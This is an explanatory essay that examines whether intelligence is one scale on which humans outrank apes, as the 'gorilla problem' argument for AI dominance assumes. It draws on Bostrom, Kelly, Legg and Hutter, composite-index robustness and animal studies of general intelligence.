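# Whether intelligence is a single scale on which humans outrank apes

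## The claim that humans outrank apes, and the argument built on it

People commonly speak of intelligence as an amount, so that one person has more of it than another, an adult has more than a toddler, and a human has more than a chimpanzee. The single-scale view extends this to all minds, whether human, animal or artificial, and ranks them in one order from less to more intelligent, with humans above the other apes. Several writers on advanced AI have built an argument about the future on that ranking. The argument is called the "gorilla problem", and Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, describes it as haunting the field. It runs as follows.

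1. Intelligence is a quantity that minds have more or less of.
2. Humans have more of it than other apes do.
3. That is why humans dominate other apes.
4. An AI could have more of it than humans do.
5. So an AI could dominate humans.

Here, one group dominates another when it can determine the other's living conditions and survival and the other cannot do the same in return. For example, humans cut down some of the forests where gorillas live and protect others, while gorillas make no comparable decisions about humans.

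Steps 1 to 3 concern animals and people, so evidence from both can test them. Steps 4 and 5 concern machines, but their meaning depends on the earlier steps. If intelligence is not a quantity, "more of it" has no clear meaning in step 2 or step 4, and step 3 explains human dominance by something that does not exist. The conclusion could still be true, but it would need a different argument, perhaps one based on particular abilities rather than on intelligence as a whole.

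Getting from steps 3 and 4 to the conclusion also requires the unstated assumption that whatever gave humans power over apes would give an AI power over humans. The only support offered for this is the case of humans and apes, so the argument depends heavily on explaining that case correctly.

### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known statement of the argument in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He attributes the human position on the planet to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. A "modest advantage in general intelligence" led humans to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and the advantage compounded as each generation built on the work of the one before. As a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Human fate would depend in the same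 way on a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence.

Bostrom calls such a machine a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A chess program that beats every grandmaster but is good at nothing else is not a superintelligence, because the definition requires breadth. Bostrom grants that animals can also surpass people in a narrow domain, as bats do in interpreting sonar signals.

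Bostrom draws intelligence as a single line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein marked along it. The last two almost touch, and an arrow for AI runs past them all. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Yudkowsky complains that people treat the dullest and the cleverest human as the two ends of the scale, when the whole human range is a tiny stretch of it. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years while it passed the mouse and the chimpanzee, then go from below the dullest human to above the cleverest in a month or so.

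Bostrom explains in an endnote that the line has one dimension "to keep the drawing simple", and that a surface in a space of many dimensions could represent a mind's abilities instead. The definition of superintelligence does not need a line either, because an intellect could outdo humans in virtually every domain even if nobody could combine its performances into one number. Bostrom is also sceptical of IQ, the obvious candidate for such a number. If somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be only a bundle of special-purpose tricks for solving the puzzles in intelligence tests. He prefers to list six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, including strategic planning, hacking and persuasion, and to ask which of them a system has mastered.

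All the same, the single quantity is more than a convenience of drawing. When Bostrom turns to how fast an AI might improve itself, he writes the growth of intelligence as an equation,

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R is the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI does the improving itself, so that O rises with I, and R stays constant, then I grows exponentially. Here I has to be one number. A list of separate abilities will not go into the equation unless somebody first decides how to combine them.

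*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay posted to an online forum, makes this the centre of its case against Bostrom's book. It identifies three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the capacity to perform most of the cognitive tasks that humans perform, a measurable quantity on one dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. It argues that Bostrom switches between them as his argument requires. Building AIs is a human task, so a machine that outdid humans at all their tasks would be better at building AIs. But runaway growth follows only if there is a single quantity whose increase leads to further increase. One reader replied beneath the essay that the single quantity was irrelevant, since an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. The reply is fair but incomplete, because it replaces Bostrom's equation with a set of equations, one for each ability,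 and we would still need to find out whether progress in one ability speeds up progress in the others.

Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, is the plainest example of an argument that ranks humans above apes on a single scale of intelligence. He compares two "highly distinguished gentlemen", Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered some 200 word symbols, and the physicist Edward Witten. Bostrom says their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired with a few extra tricks. He argues that the roughly 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor were too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery. He concludes that relatively minor changes "take us from Kanzi to Witten", and that further minor changes might take us far beyond Witten. He then traces AI's progress up the scale through mouse, chimpanzee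 and village idiot. On power, he points out that a chimpanzee is far stronger than a man of the same weight, yet its fate depends on humans.

### From ladder to tree

The idea behind the phrase "from Kanzi to Witten" is old. Aristotle arranged living things in a scale of nature, which later writers called the *scala naturae*, and for about two thousand years European naturalists assumed that animals formed a series from lower to higher, with humans near the top. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) presented a branching arrangement instead. Its only illustration is a diagram in which species split repeatedly and many lines die out, with all living species at the tips.

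Even after Darwin described evolution as a branching tree, researchers who compared the minds of different animals went on placing species on a "phylogenetic scale" from the stupidest to the brightest. *Early Comparative Psychology*, a chapter in an online textbook, traces this assumption from Darwin's day to about the 1930s. As late as 1965, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman reported that turtles behaved like fish on visual problems, and wrote of the new forms of learning that appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

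William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in a 1969 paper that the phylogenetic scale was Aristotle's scale under another name, and that no such series exists for psychologists to study. Dewey (2007) illustrates the objection with a typical series of rat, cat, monkey and human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. Each has evolved separately for millions of years under different demands, so there is no reason to expect their minds to form a smooth progression in which a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, and a clever monkey like a dull person.

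The great apes matter most for the argument. They are the chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and biologists place humans in the same family. (The smaller gibbons, or lesser apes, have a separate family.) Chimpanzees and bonobos are cousins of humans, not their ancestors. All three descend from a population that lived some six or seven million years ago and consisted of neither chimpanzees nor humans. The gorilla line branched off earlier, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. A ladder that places humans one rung above apes therefore groups chimpanzees with gorillas and ranks them below humans, even though humans are their closer relatives.

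In the comparison of Kanzi with Witten, Bostrom's 250,000 generations, at about 25 years each, span the time since the common ancestor of bonobos and humans, not a progression from bonobo to human. Both branches kept evolving throughout that time, so a bonobo may have abilities that the ancestor lacked and that humans never acquired. An ability that humans have and bonobos lack is not necessarily a human addition, because the bonobo's line may have lost it.

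The 1969 paper troubled psychologists. According to Tolman (1989), Hodos and Campbell had announced that there could be no theory in comparative psychology at all, and within two years another critic, Robert Lockard, was writing of the field's "fall". Not everyone abandoned the idea of higher and lower animals. Greenberg, replying to later criticism by Hodos and Campbell, defended anagenesis, the idea that evolution brings improvement as well as variety, and took complexity as the sign of that improvement. He proposed keeping a modified *scala naturae* made up of levels of organisation, an idea he took from the psychologist T. C. Schneirla.

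The branching tree of evolution does not rule out a single scale of intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, infers from the fact that all living species are equally evolved that there is no ladder of intelligence. But species could differ in one measurable quantity of intelligence even though none of them descends from another, just as cousins can be ranked by height though none is another's ancestor. Darwin's tree does remove the old reason for expecting such a quantity. Finding out whether it exists requires testing how animals perform.

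### What a test can show

A task is a particular problem with a score. For example, an experimenter hides a grape under one of three cups, swaps two of the cups while the ape watches, and counts how often the ape picks the right one over many trials. An ability is whatever in the animal produces the score, here perhaps the capacity to track a hidden object. A domain is a family of tasks with a common subject, such as space, quantity, tools or other minds. The cup task belongs to the domain of space, but an animal that does well on it might do badly on other spatial tasks, such as finding its way home by an unfamiliar route.

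Experimenters have to infer abilities from scores, and they can underestimate or overestimate an animal. Gibbons once had a poor reputation for problem-solving, partly because they did not pull in food by strings that lay flat on the floor. A gibbon's long, hooked fingers suit branches but are clumsy at picking a string off a flat surface. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings in the 1960s, the gibbons pulled them in. People overestimated Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse's real skill was noticing tiny movements that its questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

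Comparisons between species make the difficulty worse. An experimenter can give an ape and a child the same cups and grapes, but the child is tested by a member of its own species, has probably played similar games before, and may care more about pleasing the adult than about getting the grape, so the two may not face the same problem. A high score on one kind of task is also weak evidence of ability on other kinds, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* against using IQ tests on machines.

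### Three separate questions

Discussions of apes and AI often combine three claims in the statement "humans are more intelligent than apes": that intelligence is a single scale, that humans rank above apes, and that their rank explains their dominance. Whether each claim is true depends only partly on the others.

If humans did at least as well as gorillas on every task anyone could devise, and better on some, they would outrank gorillas however one weighted the tasks. That would not establish a scale for all minds, because it would not show that a crow outranks an octopus, or the reverse. If instead gorillas did better on some tasks and humans on others, their ranking would depend on which tasks one counted and how heavily.

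Bostrom makes such a choice openly. He allows that a zebrafish has an intelligence excellently adapted to its own needs, but explains that he is concerned with complex cognitive tasks that are relevant to humans. That choice is reasonable for his purpose, but it makes the second claim easy to establish, because humans are likely to come first on tasks picked for their relevance to humans. The third claim then needs a separate argument that power over other species depends on these same tasks.

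The timing of human growth is a problem for that argument. By Bostrom's own estimate, a few hundred thousand years ago human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and nobody thinks human brains improved at anything like this rate between the first farms and the first factories. If rank on a scale of individual intelligence explained human power, humans should have become powerful as soon as they had brains like ours.

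Bostrom's explanation that the advantage compounded may well be right, but it complicates the argument's third step, "more intelligence, therefore dominance", because something had to store and pass on what each generation learned. Bostrom also singles out the mental equipment for complex language, without which, he writes, humans might have been "just another simian species". On that account, humans owe their position to a specific ability with very large consequences rather than to a higher place on a general scale. If general rank explains human dominance, the AI to worry about is one that surpasses humans overall, but if a few abilities explain it, an AI could become dangerous while still worse than people at a great many things.

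## What it means for intelligence to be a single scale

If all minds lie on one scale, then someone who knew enough about any two of them could tell which ranks higher or whether they tie. Also, if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a total order, and people's heights form one. In a partial order, the rule about X, Y and Z still holds, but some pairs have no ranking. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandson, but two cousins are unranked because neither descends from the other.

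The single-scale view requires at least a total order, meaning a complete ranking of minds. Bostrom's growth equation requires more, because it treats intelligence as an amount. Geologists can rank minerals by which scratches which, but they can't work out from that ranking alone how much harder diamond is than quartz. Similarly, a complete ranking of minds would not define what it means for a machine's intelligence to double.

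### Three minds and two tasks

Suppose that three minds, A, B and C, take the same two tests, each marked out of ten. The scores are invented.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Index with equal weights | Index with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Each mind's pair of scores is its ability profile. A weighted index turns the profile into one number by multiplying each score by a weight for how much that task counts, then adding the results. With weights of 0.5 each, B beats A by 6.5 to 6. If the tester decides that task 1 matters more and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for task 2, A beats B by 7.2 to 5.9. A leads whenever the weight on task 1 is above 5/9. The scores are the same in every case, so the ranking changes only because the tester's opinion of the tasks does.

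C comes last whatever positive weights the tester chooses, because both A and B beat C on both tasks. One mind is superior in every respect to another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. No weighting can reverse such a lead. The converse is also true: if a lead survives every possible weighting, the leader must do at least as well on every task. If the lead survives when all the weight is on one task, the leader is not behind on that task, and the same check works for each of the others. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) showed this for the indices that economists use to rank countries, in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*.

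Superiority in every respect also doesn't depend on the units, which matters because a memory test and a test of tool use have no unit in common. Suppose the tester squares everyone's score on task 1. The ranking on that task stays the same, but A now has 81 and B has 25. With equal weights, A now wins easily where B had won before, while C is still last.

If we rank one mind above another only when it is superior in every respect, the result is a partial order, with C below both A and B but no ranking between A and B. Many pairs of minds may be like A and B, even if humans outrank gorillas as A outranks C. The argument from apes to AI concerns only apes, humans and a future machine, so the lack of a universal scale would not refute it. But the argument would then work only if the machine were also superior to humans in every respect. An AI that compared to humans as B compares to A would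 be neither more nor less intelligent than they are.

### Kelly's objection and the centre fielder

Kelly's 2017 essay draws a stronger conclusion, that intelligence is not a single dimension and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Kelly complains that technical people picture intelligence like loudness, with a genius louder than a small animal and a future AI louder still. Kelly names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and asks how anyone would rank them from least to most intelligent. We can measure many kinds of thinking, but we have no single measurement that ranks all eight. In Kelly's example, the squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and combines this with other abilities that are weak by human standards.

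Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post written in reply, argues that Kelly's conclusion does not follow from the premise. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at each of these skills, and so is a far better centre fielder. "Smarter" could have a meaning in the same way even if intelligence has many dimensions. In terms of the example above, Kelly is right about A and B and wrong about C. One reader objected beneath the post that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them objectively, but can do neither for intelligence. This makes superiority in every respect hard to establish, but it does not make the idea meaningless.

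Kelly also argues from engineering that nothing will ever be superior to humans in every respect. Every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. Two centuries of industry have produced machines that outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything that person does. The argument is weaker than it looks, because trade-offs constrain designs that have the same resources. A machine with far more memory, speed and training than a brain could do each task less well than a specialised machine and still do all of them better than people.

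The squirrel is a better point for Kelly, since a single task is enough to rule out superiority in every respect. If squirrels beat us at finding buried acorns, and that task is on the list, then humans and squirrels can't be ranked by that standard. Anyone who still calls humans more intelligent must either take the task off the list or weight it against the others.

### One number for every mind

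The most ambitious attempt to do this on principle comes from two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and distilled from them the idea of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula that applies to any agent at all, whether a person, a fly or a program:

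Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ is anything that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, as an experimenter shows an ape the cups and may give it a grape. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

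Some such weighting is unavoidable because E contains infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that an agent that reasons this way should be rewarded on average, and that weighting environments by simplicity achieves this.

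On Legg and Hutter's scale, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would outrank it. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as high. No general procedure exists for computing K, so calculation cannot settle where this scale, the best-known formal scale of intelligence, would place humans or apes.

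Critics have attacked the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. An agent could therefore perform terribly in almost all environments and still rank near the top.

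The deepest problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the reference machine, an idealised computer that somebody has to choose. Changing the machine alters the length of every description by no more than some fixed number of bits. This makes little difference when measuring a long description, but the length appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

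In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, even "do nothing", there is a machine on which the environment with the shortest description pays nothing, for ever, to any agent that departs from the rule. Under the weights such a machine produces, an agent that follows the rule can score as close to the maximum as one likes. Similarly, the most intelligent possible agent under one machine can score close to the minimum under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They call these contrived machines unnatural, but also report that an attempt to define a natural machine failed. The formula therefore yields a single number only after somebody chooses a reference machine, which it does not specify.

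Leike and Hutter also show that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent is superior in every respect to any other. If two agents earn different rewards in some environment, there is a first situation in which they act differently. One can then build an environment that leads both agents to that situation, rewards the weaker agent's choice forever afterwards, and gives nothing for any other choice. The weaker agent does better in that environment. For example, a game could reward players only for doing whatever a gorilla does first, and humans would lose to the gorilla.

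Nobody would count that game as a test of intelligence, but excluding it requires a reason for restricting the list of tasks. We could include only problems that some animal meets in its life, but that would put the squirrel's acorn problem back on the list. Or we could include only tasks that help a species control its surroundings. Humans would then easily outrank gorillas, but the claim that intelligence explains human dominance would lose much of its content, because we would have chosen the tasks for their connection with dominance.

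### Are the weights arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the philosophers who warned against giving IQ tests to machines, start from nearly the same definition as Legg and Hutter. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they refuse to reduce it to a single number. They imagine someone dividing all thinking into types of task, weighting the types, scoring a system on each and combining the scores, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. If the system scores 3.56 on this Model X, they argue, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. Any composite is arbitrary because no fact about minds determines how to divide up the tasks or how to weight them.

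Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing minds by their likeness to ours instead of ranking them on a single scale. A familiar intelligence succeeds and fails roughly where people do, or works by similar mechanisms. A strange intelligence has a pattern of abilities unlike people's, and may combine superhuman insight with blunders that hardly any human would make, even within one domain. Familiarity comes in degrees: a dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. On a single scale, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle would seem to rank far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody counts optical illusions as evidence against human intelligence, though falling for them might look just as ridiculous to a creature that did not.

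Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument succeeds against a precise scale for all minds, but it is less successful when one profile is better than another on nearly every task. Suppose that humans beat gorillas by five points on each of nineteen tasks and lose by five points on a twentieth. Gorillas score higher overall only if the twentieth task counts for more than the other nineteen together. Somebody could choose such weights but would have to defend them, and Model Y would no longer be about as plausible as Model X. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the same kind of judgement when they grant that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

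In the Human Development Index, for example, which the United Nations uses to rank countries, most of the order does not depend on the choice of weights. The index averages a country's scores for health, education and income with equal weights, which are hard to defend as the only right ones. In the 2004 figures, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three components, so no change of weights could reverse its lead. Ireland was behind on health, and moving a twentieth of the total weight from each of the other components to health put Canada ahead. Foster and colleagues checked all 15,576 pairs among 177 countries and found that just under 70 per cent kept their order under every possible weighting, and 92 per cent did so as long as each component had at least a quarter of the weight.

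But Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a good reply, which is that "nearly all the tasks" depends on how one counts tasks. Someone arguing for squirrels could divide the recovery of acorns into thirty tasks, by season, depth and type of soil, and humans would no longer lead on nearly all of them. Foster and colleagues' figures for another index, which ranks 149 countries on the environment, show how much the division matters. With two broad components, 47 per cent of the rankings held under any weighting. When the same data were split into six components, the share fell to 4 per cent, and with ten it was 1.5 per cent, although every country's overall score stayed the same. The margins matter too. If gorillas won the twentieth task by a hundred points instead of five, equal weights would put them ahead. Without a common unit, nobody can say whether a win on one task is larger than a win on another.

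### Abilities that go together

The usual defence of a single scale is that abilities are correlated. Physical fitness, for example, covers many abilities, and people who do well at one tend to do well at the others, though a good sprinter may be a poor high jumper. If we plotted everyone's results on many physical tests as points in space, they would form a long, thin cloud, and a person's position along its length would predict most of their separate results. Two people far apart along the cloud would rank in the same order under almost any weighting of the tests, but the order of two people close together would depend on the weighting.

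If the three components of an index were unrelated, each country in a pair would have an even chance of leading on each, and the same country would lead on all three in only a quarter of pairs. The actual figure for the Human Development Index is near 70 per cent because healthy countries also tend to be educated and rich. With twenty unrelated tasks, one mind would lead another on all of them in about one pair in half a million. A follow-up article by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, *Composite Indices*, shows formally that the share of rankings that stay the same when the weights change depends on how strongly the components are associated.

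Even strong correlation does not settle close comparisons. Only four of the 45 pairwise rankings among the top ten countries in the 2004 index held under every weighting. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of the improvements countries made on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under a selected set of alternative weights. A claim that one version of an AI system is slightly more intelligent than the last may also depend on the weights chosen.

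A correlation measured in one population also may not hold in another. Among people, good runners are often decent swimmers, but that connection disappears when we compare cheetahs with dolphins, whose bodies suit different skills. So the fact that mental abilities correlate among humans is no evidence that they correlate across species or among machines. Researchers have to measure that separately for animals and for AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations to be weak, and part of their case depends on this, because a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If they turned out to be strong, a rough scale could be useful even though no one could defend its exact weights.

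### Realists and pluralists

Part of the dispute over the scale is whether there is anything for it to measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two positions that AI researchers tend to hold without stating them. Realists think that a single, universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless.

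Desert ants illustrate the disagreement. An ant crossing featureless ground finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that used landmarks would do better. A realist holds that the ant and a human hiker are both finding approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that the abstract problem exists only in the analyst's description, and that the ant and the hiker have different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

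Many researchers fall in between. A researcher may believe that intelligence is one process and still test each domain separately, because no universal test is practical yet. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes defining generality by breadth of performance, without any claim about what produces that performance. It starts with a system's average performance over a chosen collection of tasks. Somebody still has to choose the collection. Two systems can also have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the paper adds a measure of how performance varies with difficulty.

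The failure of a single scale would not be enough to justify full pluralism. Even if A and B cannot be ranked against each other, it may still be possible to rank A above C. To rule that out too, a pluralist must argue that the tasks differ for different minds, so that an ape and a child in front of the same three cups are taking different tests. This is sometimes true, as it was of the gibbons and the strings on the floor. But raising the strings solved that problem, which suggests that experimenters can sometimes make a comparison fair.

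Pluralism also risks making "intelligent" a term that distinguishes nothing. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that if a mind is intelligent whenever it copes with its own surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent. They suggest that a pluralist should look at other properties, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to other agents. Because danger is a relation between particular parties, a pluralist can agree that humans are dangerous to gorillas, and ask whether an AI would be dangerous to humans, without ranking any of them by intelligence.

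## Whether one general factor runs through animal minds

Psychologists have studied how people's mental abilities correlate for more than a century, and have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. They call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical factor, g, for general intelligence. This factor summarises differences between individuals of one species, so finding it in every species would not show that humans outrank apes. Ranking species on a single scale would require a separate factor, written as a capital G, which researchers compute from the average scores of whole species.

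### From a table of correlations to a factor

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to several hundred people and finds a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of tests. A correlation is 1 if scores on two tests rise exactly in step, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

| | Memory | Words | Shapes | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
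| Words | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sums | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The psychologist then looks for the weighted index of the four tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. When we ranked minds A, B and C, the tester chose the weights, but here the correlations fix them. If we scale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. The best index weights them equally, since no test stands out, and it accounts for

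1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9

of the 4 units, or 47.5 per cent. Statisticians call this index the first principal component. Each test correlates with it at 0.69, a figure known as the test's loading.

Using few tests inflates the percentage. If the four tests were uncorrelated, a first component would still account for 25 per cent of the variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total. With three uncorrelated tests, it would account for 33 per cent. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance the tests share, and would put the figure in the example at 30 per cent instead of 47.5.

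In humans, g typically explains around 40 per cent of the variance in test scores, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the evidence from animals. The rest is specific to narrower groups of tests or to single tests. Human g also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than separate abilities do. Its average correlation with working memory, the capacity to hold and update information for a few seconds while using it, is 0.72.

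The g factor is useful, but a person's score on it gives only their position relative to the other people tested, not an absolute amount.

### Positive within species, negative between them

The table below gives invented scores for three animals from each of two species on a test of finding hidden food and a test of using tools.

| Animal | Hidden food | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Species P, first animal | 2 | 6 |
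| Species P, second animal | 3 | 7 |
| Species P, third animal | 4 | 8 |
| **Average of P** | **3** | **7** |
| Species Q, first animal | 6 | 2 |
| Species Q, second animal | 7 | 3 |
| Species Q, third animal | 8 | 4 |
| **Average of Q** | **7** | **3** |

Within each species the two abilities correlate perfectly, so each species has the strongest possible g. But P is better on average with tools and Q is better on average at finding food, and we can't tell from either g which species is more intelligent. If all six animals were pooled regardless of species, the correlation would be −0.71.

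A species whose members all had identical minds would have no g, however clever they were, because their scores would not vary. It could still outscore another species on every test. Looking for g within chimpanzees and within humans therefore cannot settle whether the two species belong on a common scale.

### Mice, monkeys, birds and bees

The longest series of animal studies is on mice. Matzel and colleagues gave laboratory mice five learning tasks and repeatedly found that performance correlated positively across all of them. The first factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variance (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*), which is close to the human figure. But the tasks may have been too similar. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that mouse batteries that supposedly test diverse abilities consist basically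 of spatial tasks.

*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) used a broader battery of 11 tasks on 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, a monkey saw food go behind the same screen five times and then behind a different one, and had to resist searching the old place. In another, it had to grab a swinging raisin. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were only 0.25 to 0.54. The raisin task, a doubtful test of thinking, had the lowest. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, which here averages about 13 per cent.

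Results from birds are more mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, switching to a new rule when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and pecking quickly at a target. They expected all the measures to correlate positively, but not all did. The analysis produced two components of about equal size, and younger birds did better than older ones on one of them. When the researchers left out the pecking task, which may not measure thinking, every remaining measure loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 or 45 per cent of the variance. However, two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and learning pairs of pictures barely loaded on the component.

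van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) showed how much depends on the choice of tasks in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. They raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks, which yielded no significant general factor. They then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen sets did yield a factor, which explained between 28 and 35 per cent of the variance. A team that had happened to choose one of those fourteen sets would have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

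An even smaller set of tasks can make a weak pattern look strong. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports results from 38 wild pied babblers that completed three tasks. The correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.65, 0.29 and 0.14, and only the largest was statistically significant. The first component still explained 59.5 per cent of the variance, well above the human figure, but it would have explained 33 per cent even if the tasks were unrelated.

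A general factor also seems to explain about as much of the variation in honeybees' performance as in people's. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed another team's experiments. The "law" is a proposal by the psychologist Christopher Chabris that mental abilities correlate positively in any animal with an organised nervous system. Bees learned which of two signals brought sugar, then learned the reverse, then learned that either of two signals brought sugar but both together did not. A general factor explained 46.8 per cent of the variance when the signals were colours and 52.3 per cent when they were smells, against 45.9 per cent in a meta-analysis of human studies. The similarity of the tasks, which all involve learning which signals bring sugar, explains these percentages better than the idea that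 bees' minds are at least as general as people's. The simplest task loaded on the factor at 0.94 for colours and 0.997 for smells, so for smells the "general" factor was almost identical to skill at that one task.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) avoided these problems by analysing the correlations between pairs of abilities directly. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, they collected 555 such correlations and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals. A first principal component can make correlations this weak look stronger. If five tests all correlated at 0.185, the first component would explain 35 per cent of the variance, which looks much like human g, while factor analysis would give 18.5 per cent. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues take a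 more favourable view of the evidence, citing a later reanalysis and extension of the same data in which a general factor explained 30 per cent of the variance.

The true correlations may be higher than 0.185, because random error in tests lowers the correlations between scores. If two abilities correlate at 0.4 but half the variance in each test is random error, the scores will correlate at only about 0.2. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), Bohn, Eckert and colleagues measured this error by giving 43 great apes the same small set of tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Most tasks measured individual differences well, but in one, where apes chose the larger of two amounts of food, about half the variance was error. After allowing for error, they found correlations between some of the abilities. But their sample mixed gorillas, orangutans,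 bonobos and chimpanzees, so those correlations may partly come from differences between species.

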